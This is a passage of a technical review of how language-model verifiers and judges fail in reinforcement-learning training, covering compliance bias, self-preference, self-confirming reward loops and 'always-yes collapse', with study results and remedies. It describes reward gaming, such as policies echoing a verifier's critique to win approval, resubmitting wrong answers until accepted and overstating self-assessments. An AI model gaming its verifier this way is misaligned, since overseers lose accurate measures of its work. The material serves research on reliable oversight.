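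Every arrangement with a second review scored below a single review, because the extra round added many more false alarms than real errors. Song got the best result by running three independent reviews and keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two, which raised F1 to 39.3%.

### Did the revisions fix the problems?

If a score rises after a revision, the work may have improved or the judge may have become more generous. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked this by hand in *LLM-REVal*. They had language models review research papers, revised the low-scoring papers in response to the reviews, and resubmitted them. The current version uses GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewers. On a scale from 1 to 10, scores rose by 0.26 to 0.30 for papers written by people and by 0.27 to 0.43 for papers written by a language model.

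Some of this rise may be regression to the mean. The researchers chose the human papers for revision because all three reviewers had scored them below 6. A group chosen for its low scores will include some papers that scored low by chance, and those will tend to score higher next time even if nobody changes them.

The researchers then compared 22 papers with their revisions and looked for complaints that appeared in the original reviews but not in the new ones. They excluded 56 that a change to the text couldn't have fixed, such as requests for new baselines, which left 174. Two annotators found that the revisions had addressed 81 of these (46.55%).

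The other 93 complaints disappeared although nobody had fixed the problem, as did the 56 that rewriting couldn't fix. Together they make up 149 (65%) of the 230 complaints that disappeared. A developer who measured progress by counting disappeared complaints would overestimate it almost threefold.

The 65% doesn't measure compliance bias. As Li and colleagues describe the process, new reviews start from the content of the revised paper, so the reviewers wouldn't know which complaints the author had tried to address. Language models may raise different complaints each time they read a paper. A second review of the unrevised papers would show how many complaints disappear by chance.

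*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) gives a more encouraging picture of a grader that has no record of its earlier comments. Seven current models wrote and graded data science projects in every combination of author and grader, with two rounds of revision. The grader received a 26-item rubric, the project's files and a report on whether the code ran. The average score rose from 59% to 76%.

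The feedback seems to have helped somewhat. Final projects averaged 73% with feedback, compared with 65% when the writers had the same extra time but no feedback. These scores came from the six models other than the writer, usually including the one that had given the feedback. Most of the difference came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which often made up its data until a grader objected. The other six writers averaged 78% with feedback and 74% without it. When the writers had all their working time in one long session, four of the seven came within three points of their score with feedback.

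Individual score changes were much less reliable. When the same grader scored the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. About half of the changes in the last round were smaller than the grader's own variation.

Alexander also tracked what happened after a project lost marks on a rubric item. The writer changed a relevant file in 76% of cases. After those changes, the item's score rose 47% of the time, fell 6% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. A grader that gave credit for any visible response would probably have raised more of those scores.

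## How else can a verifier's errors come back to it?

A clean context stops a verifier from reading its old critiques, but the errors in those critiques can return in other ways. The policy can repeat them in its next step, and a verifier with the same weights can misread the same evidence again. If developers keep training the verifier, its mistaken scores can affect the data it learns from. In one *Guided Verifier* run, the verifier approved its own misapplication of a geometry rule even though its old critiques were hidden.

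### When the policy repeats the critique

In the bakery example, the verifier wrongly tells the policy that Monday's bar stands at 20. The policy might reply, "Thank you for the correction. As you pointed out, Monday's bar stands at 20." Deleting the critique then helps very little, because the policy's step still contains the figure and shows that it came from the verifier.

Training could make this kind of reply more common. Suppose a verifier with compliance bias scores steps in a clean context. It can tell that a policy followed its critique only if the reply mentions it, which means only such replies earn a bonus. If two attempts are otherwise equal, GRPO will favour the one that says it followed the critique. This is a prediction, not a reported result, but developers could test it by tracking how often such phrases appear during training.

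They could also delete the phrases or penalise them. Kimi K2, a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, judges some of its own answers during training. According to a tutorial by the cloud provider DigitalOcean, the rules for this judging forbid opening praise and self-justification. A similar rule would remove the thanks from the bakery reply, but it couldn't remove the 20, because the verifier has to see that figure to score it. Rules about wording therefore reduce how much of the critique reaches the verifier through the policy's text, but they don't keep all of it out.

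The policy's earlier steps also give the verifier a clue about earlier feedback. The policy first wrote 40 and then changed it to 20, so the verifier can guess that someone asked for the change. *Guided Verifier* has this leak, and so does one of the rewards in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a study of how to train critics for open-ended writing. For that reward, a judge compares a first draft with its revision without seeing the critique. The judge can't check the revision against the critique's instructions, but it can partly infer them from the differences between the drafts.

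Another reward in the same study also shows the judge the critique. The judge considers whether the author incorporated the feedback, whether the feedback addressed a real weakness and whether that aspect of the text improved. The first condition deliberately gives some credit for compliance. The other two protect against a bad critique only if the judge can recognise one. A judge that misread the bakery chart the same way the critic did would count all three conditions as met.

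### How many of its own errors does a model catch?

The policy and the verifier in *Guided Verifier* start from the same Qwen3-VL model. That would matter less if models usually caught their own mistakes on a second look. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, do so. Each model solved competition problems from OlympiadBench and then checked its own solutions.

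| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions that the model rejected | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Rejected solutions that were wrong | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Approved solutions that were wrong | 46.3% | 44.4% |

The models' rejections were reliable, but their approvals were almost no evidence that a solution was right. The table implies that keeping only the approved solutions would have reduced the share of wrong ones from about 50% to 47% for Qwen3-4B and from about 47% to 44% for Qwen3-8B. J, the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong answers, is only about 0.12 for Qwen3-4B and 0.09 for Qwen3-8B, so a small additional bias could make it negative.

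The set-up encouraged approval, because the instructions were to reject a solution only for a specific error that changed the answer, and to approve it when in doubt. The solution also appeared in the model's own turn of the chat, which made models more lenient in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues. The models ran without their extended reasoning mode, and larger models with time to reason would probably catch more errors. The test also didn't include a different model of similar ability for comparison, so the low catch rate could reflect the difficulty of the problems as well as the shared weights.

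Xu and colleagues propose NOPO, a method that makes rejected solutions less likely and gives approved ones no direct reward. The penalty on a rejected solution is proportional to the share of its group that the verifier approved, so a group with no approvals has no effect. In programming, where a few public tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was about 3 to 7 percentage points higher with NOPO than with GRPO. On OlympiadBench, where the verifier rejected few solutions, NOPO was 0.9 points ahead of GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points behind with the larger one.

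NOPO therefore limits the damage from shared errors, but these errors can still come back to the verifier. If the policy and the verifier share a misreading, the verifier still approves it, though it earns no direct reward.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A verifier built from the policy's model might also rate the policy's answers too highly. This bias is called *self-preference*, and it is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for failing to separate the bias from real differences in quality. For example, a model whose answers are always better than a much weaker rival's would be correct to prefer its own every time.

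*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding names is not much of a remedy. Removing the scoring guide didn't weaken the bias.

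*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that detailed criteria don't eliminate self-preference. The study uses a ratio in which values above 1 indicate self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judge recognised as its own. The ratio was still 1.48 among the texts that each judge found most predictable, so the bias doesn't seem to come only from judges favouring predictable text, which their own usually is.

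The effect on training may be smaller than these results suggest. All the attempts in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so an equal bonus for that policy's style cancels out. Self-preference does harm when some attempts resemble the verifier's writing more than others. An attempt that copies the wording of a critique contains the verifier's own writing, so the verifier might favour it even with the critique hidden and every acknowledgement deleted. These studies compared answers from different models, so they don't test this.

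Using an unrelated model as the verifier would reduce self-preference and shared misreadings to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, but it wouldn't stop the policy from repeating the critique.

### When the most common answer becomes the answer key

A frozen verifier repeats its errors, but training can make errors more frequent. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in systems where a policy supplies its own reward. In the simplest version, which has no critic, the policy answers a question several times and the system treats the most common answer as correct.

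Suppose the policy answers the bakery question eight times, giving 70 five times and the right answer, 60, three times. The majority rule gives a reward of 1 to each 70 and 0 to each 60. In this *self-confirming loop*, the update makes 70 more common, so the next majority is larger. A softer rule rewards each answer with its share of the attempts, but 70 still gets more (0.625) than 60 (0.375).

Tan and colleagues define three measures of what goes wrong. *Reward noise* is the average distance between the reward rᵢ that the system uses and the reward rᵢ* that an answer key would give:

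ρ_noise = (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ*|

In the example, it is 1 under the majority rule and 0.625 under the softer rule. *Coupling* measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own opinion. If r̃ᵢ is the reward based on the policy's answers alone, then

ρ_selfbias = 1 − (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − r̃ᵢ|

Coupling is 1 under both rules because the policy's answers are the only source of the reward. The third measure, *skew*, shows whether the errors mostly favour wrong answers. It is the ratio of reward withheld from right answers to reward wrongly given to wrong ones, minus the ratio that would result if errors were equally common among right and wrong answers. A negative skew means the system gives too much reward to wrong answers.

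To separate these effects, the researchers trained a small model on arithmetic and corrupted a perfect reward in controlled ways. More noise lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. Strong coupling helped when the policy's most common answer was right and did harm when it was wrong. When the policy judged its own answers, coupling was lower overall than with the voting rules, but it could remain high for wrong answers, where it does the most damage.

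Their remedy, RLER, gets the reward from more than one policy, by default two with eight attempts each. Suppose the second policy answers 60 six times and 70 twice. Averaged over both policies, 60 has a share of 56% and becomes the majority answer. The majority rule would then reverse all eight of the first policy's rewards and lower its coupling from 1 to 0.

RLER blends the majority rule with the softer one, giving the majority rule more weight when the policies' combined confidence is higher. If we leave out an adjustment for how confident each policy was in its wording, the reward for 60 would be 0.81 and the reward for 70 would be 0.19. RLER also trains on fewer of the majority's attempts when confidence is low. The two policies learn from different questions, which keeps them from becoming too similar, and the researchers merge them into one model at the end.

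RLER was tested with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of maths problems. The table shows the average accuracy and how often at least one of eight attempts was right.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy (%) | At least one of eight right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Policy judging its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Majority answer | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3 | 51.2 |
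| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER beat the best earlier method by 2.2 percentage points and came within 1.4 points of training with an answer key. (The paper's figures of 6.2% and 3.6% are relative.) The policy that judged its own answers lost almost half its accuracy. Every method without an answer key, including RLER, lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right. These methods seem to have made the policies more consistent partly by eliminating right answers that the policies had sometimes found before.

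RLER weakens the loop in training. It helps with shared errors only when the policies disagree, since two policies that make the same mistake will confirm it. The method later merges the policies' weights, so they probably start from the same model. When their combined majority was wrong, reward noise was still 50.5%, compared with 65.5% if the system had trained on every attempt. The experiments don't include written critiques, so they don't test what happens when the policy repeats one.

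### A verifier that learned to say yes

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar loop in a model that does write judgements. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, with items such as whether the response has exactly three bullet points. Cohere's language model Command R7B then wrote responses and answered yes or no to each item. The reward was the share of yes answers. The same weights served as policy and verifier, so training changed both.

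The researchers measured the real quality of the responses with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Command R7B's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps.

Dash and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the model is likely to be overconfident about the kinds of responses it finds easiest to write, which is the problem of shared weights again. The other is that an update can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the verifier more likely to answer yes, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse". Once the verifier approves every item, all the responses in a group tie and GRPO gets no learning signal, so most of the damage probably happens before the collapse is complete.

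Another of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. When the initial model served as a fixed verifier, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost the same as its starting score. Sharing the initial model's errors was enough to prevent improvement, but the large decline occurred only when the verifier changed along with the policy. This comparison is rough because the runs had different lengths. In the same 200 steps, the policy reached 82.4% with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and 84.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Those models are also more capable, so the gain may not come from their independence.

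To stabilise self-verification, Dash and colleagues made three changes:

- The model votes several times on each item, which reduces random errors.
- It also trains as a verifier, using examples with known labels and its own recent responses. It labels the recent ones by vote. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as failed if at most 37.5% are, and the training skips the items in between.
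- A penalty makes yes votes less likely on responses that failed at least one item.

After 100 steps, the model scored 75.6% with known labels, three votes per item and a light penalty. A heavier penalty gave 74.8%, perhaps because it also discouraged correct yes votes. Adding the model's own recent responses raised the score from 75.6% to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

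The best result is 3 points above the starting score and well below the results with outside verifiers. The runs with safeguards stopped at 100 steps, while the run without them continued to 400, so these results don't show that the safeguards prevent collapse over a longer period.

Only the known labels add outside information about the responses. If the model wrongly answers yes in three quarters of its votes, that answer becomes a training example, so the labels made by vote can preserve an error. The known labels and the penalty counteract the drift in training, but they correct shared misreadings only for the kinds of requirement that the known labels cover.

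### A separate verifier that still learns from the policy

Giving the verifier its own weights prevents the policy's updates from directly making it more lenient. *Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) does this but continues to update the verifier. Its policy answers questions about images and videos and learns how much reasoning each question needs. The verifier, a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, scores how well the reasoning fits the visual evidence and receives no gradients from the policy's training.

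Every 100 steps, the researchers retrain this verifier on the policy's attempts. They pair the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards in each group and keep up to 2,000 pairs whose rewards differ by more than 0.15. They then train the verifier on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output in each pair more likely.

The reward that ranks the attempts includes both correctness, with a weight of 1, and the verifier's own score, with a weight of 0.35. Kulkarni and Fazli argue that correctness dominates, so a wrong attempt will rank below a correct one even if the verifier scores it higher. But correctness can't separate attempts that are all right or all wrong. If nothing else differs, a gap of 0.43 in the verifier's score is enough to create a training pair, and the verifier's score has then selected its own training data.

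The pairs also consist of the policy's attempts, not judgements of those attempts. Retraining on them may therefore make the verifier more like the policy and increase the number of errors the two share. The table shows the policy's results on three benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the starting model.

| Verifier's part in the reward | MMMU (%) | EMMA (%) | Video-MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 25.7 | 55.5 |
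| Frozen verifier | 53.8 | 26.1 | 55.3 |
| Verifier retrained every 100 steps | 54.5 | 27.3 | 56.9 |

The frozen verifier gave no clear benefit, and the retrained one did better on all three benchmarks. Since the final scores depend on correct answers and not on the verifier's output, the retraining seems to have improved the policy itself.

Video-FLAIR's verifier has separate weights, which rules out the direct drift towards yes that occurred in Soft-SVeRL. The answer key limits the verifier's influence over its own training data but doesn't remove it. The key can't filter out unsupported reasoning that happens to end in a right answer, and the experiments don't show how often the retrained verifier approves such reasoning.

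### Checking the judge against something else

Developers of larger systems also let models judge themselves, but they train the judge on outside evidence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* describes a model that acts as its own critic on tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a research report. Moonshot updates this critic with data from the model's attempts at tasks that have checkable answers. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model, explains that the critic compares pairs of answers using internal rubrics.

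The checkable tasks interrupt the training loop because the critic no longer learns only from its own judgements. But the method relies on better judgement in maths and programming carrying over to writing. If the policy and the critic make the same error about what makes a good report, no programming test will reveal it. When the model's 2026 successor launched, Moonshot did not disclose how it was trained, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, so it is unclear whether the company kept this arrangement.

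*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, combines self-judgement and outcome rewards on the same task. The policy compares each attempt with the others in its group, and the attempt's share of wins is added to its outcome reward. This is meant to separate attempts that the outcome reward scores equally. The outcome reward keeps training tied to accuracy, but when it scores a whole group equally, it can't correct the judge's errors, and GRPO's normalisation would magnify them.

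A verifier can also be rewarded for a bad critique if its verdict is correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier's reward depended on the format of its output and how close its score was to an expert's. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws.

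The researchers added a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Experts rated verifier outputs to provide its training data. The verifier's reward became a product of three parts, so an invented flaw would reduce it even when the score was right:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores remained as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so ratings from experts who had not helped train either model would have been stronger evidence.

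Shao and colleagues also found that when the proof-writing model assessed its own work in the same output, it tended to call proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. The proof writer had started from the verifier's weights, so a shared origin doesn't always make two models miss the same errors. The researchers then rewarded the proof writer for honest self-assessment, giving the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a writer that admits the failure and explains it well gets 0.24, while one that calls the proof perfect gets nothing. Because the self-assessment reward depends on the verifier, it only helps when the verifier is right.

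In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without human help. It generated several independent analyses of each proof and used the meta-verifier to check any problems they reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1.

Repeated analysis helps with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw, eight analyses will all miss it only 6% of the time. But if the verifier can never detect the flaw, more analyses won't help. The proof will be labelled correct, and the verifier will learn to approve others like it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements. Experts who graded the finished system's competition proofs found that it had fully solved five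 of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The verifier's errors evidently did not keep compounding, though some shared errors may have survived.

Some systems judge critiques by their results. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) addresses the same problem of right verdicts with faulty reasoning. The model uses a critique to revise its answer several times, and the critique earns more reward when more of the revisions are correct. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) similarly trains a critic of web pages. Browser tests establish which requirements a page meets. The critic first learns to match those results, then also earns reward when its advice leads to a page that works better.

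In the bakery example, the critique that misread Monday's bar as 20 would lead to the wrong answer, 70, so it would earn no credit for helpfulness even if the policy followed it exactly. The answer key doesn't contain the verifier's misreading, so this method counteracts both the training loop and the errors that come from shared weights. It requires an answer key or a working test, and it doesn't stop the policy from repeating the critique to the verifier.

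## What is lost when a verifier forgets what it said?

A clean context removes good critiques as well as bad ones. Suppose the verifier in the bakery example counts the gridlines correctly and writes in its critique that Monday's bar stands at 30, but the policy submits 40 again. With the critique in view, the verifier only has to compare two numbers, but without it the verifier has to find the misreading again and may fail.

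The best reason to let a verifier see its earlier feedback is that finding a fault is usually harder than checking whether a known fault has been fixed, and checking requires a record of the fault. The more accurate a verifier's critiques are, the more is lost when it can't see them, and the less often compliance bias can do harm.

### Checking whether a fault has gone

Reviewers without a record of their earlier feedback can lose track of faults. When Li and colleagues compared AI reviews of papers before and after revision, most of the complaints that disappeared were about problems nobody had fixed. A reviewer with the old list could have checked each complaint against the revised paper.

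A list that nobody updates can also mislead. Alenezi (2026) measured this in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, using 441 complaints about small Python programs. Each program went through a few edits, some of which fixed the fault, fixed part of it or brought it back. Hidden tests showed whether each version still had the fault. The table compares three policies, each with three checks per complaint.

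| When the system ran its checks | Faulty versions marked as fixed | Returning faults caught | Check runs per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the first "fixed" verdict | 30% | 0% | 3.51 |
| After every edit | 11% | 80% | 8.73 |
| After edits to code the checks depended on | 11% | 80% | 5.73 |

The remaining 11% came from gaps in the checks. When the only check was the reviewer's own example, running it after every edit still marked 37% of faulty versions as fixed. In one case, the reviewer points out that a function accepts −3 as a quantity. The author blocks negative numbers but still lets in zero, so the revision passes the reviewer's example and the fault remains. A verifier that checks only whether the policy followed the critique can make this mistake even when the critique was right. (Alenezi designed the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example, so the 37% is not an estimate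 for real code.)

The record helped when it told the system what to test again, and did harm when it replaced the test.

Records also save repeated work, but the measured savings are modest. Alenezi's selective policy ran 34% fewer checks than the policy that rechecked after every edit, but took 3.3 times as long. The checks ran in microseconds, which was less time than it took to track the code they depended on. With slower checks, such as calls to a language model, tracking should save time overall. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) passed the identifiers of unresolved issues from one revision of a plan to the next. This cut revision calls from 39 to 36 and checks from 510 to 474, but produced no more valid plans. The model revising the plans held the memory, so the result is weak evidence about verifiers.

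### Contradictions and repeated submissions

A verifier that judges afresh each time can contradict itself. *KnowGPO* (2026) describes a system for training search agents in which a verifier judges, after every step, which of the required facts the agent has established. An established fact should stay established, but five candidate verifiers reversed that verdict in 5.2% to 6.5% of updates. These rates were similar even though the verifiers' agreement with human labels ranged from 61% to 95%, so consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. A reversal may also correct an earlier false approval, which a verifier that stuck to its record would leave in place.

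Some contradictions are due to chance. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. Its verdicts changed 6.4% of the time on average, although all ten agreed for 80% of the pairs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI models at a higher temperature on answers chosen to be similar in quality. The models departed from their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time, and a stable majority took 11 repeats on average. The order of the answers varied between trials, so a preference for one position may explain some of the disagreement.

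Random errors mostly slow training, as Rad and colleagues showed, whereas a policy can learn to trigger compliance bias. But a policy can also benefit from random errors if it is allowed to submit the same wrong answer repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. If each verdict were independent, a wrong answer submitted three times would have a 71% chance of being approved at least once, whereas resubmitting would not help if the verdict never changed.

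Requiring a new answer after each rejection is safer. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the share of accepted answers that will be wrong as b / (a + b), where a is the chance that a new answer is right and accepted, and b is the chance that it is wrong and accepted. If half of the new answers are wrong and the verifier has the error rates above, a is 0.419, b is 0.168, and 29% of accepted answers will be wrong, however many rejections came first. Resubmitting the same wrong answer until the verifier accepts it raises that share to 100%.

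Chance doesn't explain every such approval. In *Guided Verifier*, the step-240 verifier approved what the policy kept repeating, even at temperature zero, after the verifier's context had filled up with the policy's unopposed claims.

### When two looks are better than one

An earlier critique records one look at the evidence. If the verifier's errors on a second look are independent of those on the first, combining the two judgments can be more accurate than using either alone. The simplest rule is to accept a step only if the verifier approves it both times. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives the general form, in which a false positive rate of p falls to pⁿ if n independent checks must all pass.

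Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of right ones. If the errors of two looks have correlation ρ, both will accept a wrong step with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is 0.3. The table also shows the false rejections and J, the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong steps.

| Looks | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 10% | 0.60 |
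| Two, independent errors | 9% | 19% | 0.72 |
| Two, correlation 0.34 | 16% | 16% | 0.68 |
| Two, correlation 0.53 | 20% | 14% | 0.66 |
| Two, identical errors | 30% | 10% | 0.60 |

The two middle correlations come from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A verifier that looks at the same image twice applies the same weights to the same evidence, so its errors are probably even more strongly correlated. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

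If a verifier reads its first verdict before scoring again, anchoring is likely to make the two verdicts even more correlated. The earlier critique is therefore most useful as a second opinion if the verifier doesn't see it until after giving the new score. This supports storing critiques, but not putting them in the scoring context.

### Feedback the verifier could not have written alone

A verifier that still has the chart can reread a bar's value, but it can't reconstruct a failed test or a user's complaint. Tayal and colleagues draw this distinction in their survey. Self-critique works badly when the critic shares the author's blind spots, and it can't supply knowledge the model lacks, whereas search results and program output can. With that kind of feedback, the model typically fails by attributing an accurately reported error to the wrong cause.

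A clean context should keep an error message from an earlier test but leave out the verifier's explanation of it. The message also needs a label showing which version of the work it belongs to, since a later revision may have fixed the error. Where possible, the system should run the test again.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, show what can happen when a judge lacks this information. They created 2,000 faulty answers by planting four kinds of error in answers to 500 hard prompts. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's explanation of the fault and once without. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the explanation and 86.3% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it.

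Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions without seeing the explanation. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred that revision in 80.9% of cases for Qwen3-8B, but in only 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the answer that was still wrong.

The judge could usually recognise the planted errors. When it compared the original answers with the faulty ones, which differed in little else, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Other changes in the revisions probably distracted it, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it favoured changes of style. The faults that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix without feedback also seem to have been harder for models to judge. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on faults it could fix unaided and 72.2% of the time on faults it could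 fix only with feedback.

On 1,000 examples from real conversations, the judge preferred the fixed answer in only 34% of the relevant cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are less reliable than those for planted errors. To decide which revisions counted as fixed, the researchers used a judge that could see the feedback, which can cause compliance bias. This does little harm with planted errors, where the feedback is correct by design, and that judge agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Feedback from real users can be wrong, and the kappa for those examples was only 0.24.

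The judge comparing the two revisions never sees the complaint, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes seeing it would prevent.

### Training on the feedback itself

Two methods from early 2026 put feedback directly into training so that the policy can learn from more than a score. They differ in how much they rely on that feedback being correct.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use one model as both student and teacher. The student answers a question x. The teacher is the same model with the feedback f added to its context, and it doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates how likely each token of the student's answer is, now that the feedback is known. The advantage of token yₜ is

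Aₜ = log [ P(yₜ | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

If the feedback raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the token's advantage is log 3, or about +1.1, and a drop from 0.6 to 0.2 gives −1.1. This method can identify the tokens that caused the error, unlike GRPO with a single final score.

On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution when another of the student's attempts had produced one.

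The researchers also tested adding the student's original attempt to the feedback the teacher saw, which made the teacher more likely to repeat that attempt. When the teacher wrote its own answers, the share that produced the same program output as the student's attempt rose from 10.1% to 30.0%. The trained student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. In this test, extra history made the teacher worse, though the history was an attempt and not a critique.

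The formula doesn't check whether the feedback is right. Given the mistaken bakery critique as feedback, the teacher would make the figure 20 more likely, and the student would learn it. The method therefore suits program output better than a verifier's opinions.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, answers a question, receives a critique from a much larger model and answers again. Training then makes a good second answer more likely when the policy sees only the original question, so that it no longer needs the critique. The advantage of a second answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers.

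For example, suppose one of four first answers is right and the critiques lead to four right second answers. Comparing the second answers with each other would give them all an advantage of zero. Comparing them with the first answers' average reward of 0.25 gives each an advantage of +0.75. If a bad critique leads to a wrong second answer, that answer gets −0.25 and becomes less likely, even if the critique suggested it.

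On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, the policy got 80.2% right without any feedback at test time, compared with 37.3% after ordinary GRPO. The gain on MATH500 was much smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8%. Replacing the critique with a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gave worse results, so the text itself contributed. In a second version, the policy also learned to predict the critiques, which raised the two scores to 88.0% and 56.7%, but it would learn to predict the critic's mistakes too.

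### Keeping the record away from the score

In tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, telling a judge to disregard old verdicts worked only partly, and asking for step-by-step analysis did not remove the verdicts' influence. The alternatives control what the verifier can read when it scores.

Song and colleagues define their training so that the critic's input can include earlier answers and critiques, while the reward depends only on the original question and the current answer. Their main experiments stop at the second answer, so they hardly test what the critic gains from its memory. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the writer has the memory instead, and stores the evaluator's comments in files for later tasks. The evaluator scores each text against a private rubric.

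Shortening the scorer's memory is not an adequate substitute for erasing it. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for reviewing telescope proposals, gives its reviewer only the two most recent sets of drafts and reports, because a full history would not fit. But the latest critique is the most likely to cause compliance bias, because the author has just followed it.

A verifier could score each new step in a clean context, before it sees its old critique, and be unable to change that score later. It would then receive the old critique and use it to write the next one, including a reminder if the policy had ignored a request. The system could also ask for a second score then and keep it out of the reward. Comparing the two scores would provide the data needed to measure compliance bias. This is still a proposal for verifiers, and it would need an extra call at every step.

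*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), by Dhuliawala and colleagues, is a partial precedent. A model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them and then revises the draft. In the "factored" version, the model answers each question in a separate context without the draft, so it can't copy the draft's mistakes. This produced more accurate biographies than writing the questions and answers together with the draft in view. The hidden text was a draft rather than a critique, but the order is the same, with the model checking first and comparing afterwards.

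Blind second marking of exams works similarly. The second examiner marks a script without seeing the first examiner's mark or comments, and the two then compare marks and settle any difference. Evidence from academic conferences suggests why it matters that they mark independently before comparing. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that rebuttal and discussion bring reviewers' scores closer together. But when NeurIPS compared separate committees, the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Agreement within a committee was therefore little evidence that another committee would agree.

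A verifier could keep **a list of open issues without verdicts**. In the bakery example, the list would contain "check the height of Monday's bar" instead of "Monday's bar stands at 20". The verifier would know where to look but would have to read the bar again. Alenezi's experiment supports the general idea for code, where a program can run the checks. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a repair agent works through a related list, a reviewer's unresolved comments, until none remain or five rounds have passed. A revision doesn't trigger a fresh review, which prevents endless loops but could let a bad repair through. Neither work tests whether neutral wording reduces compliance bias.

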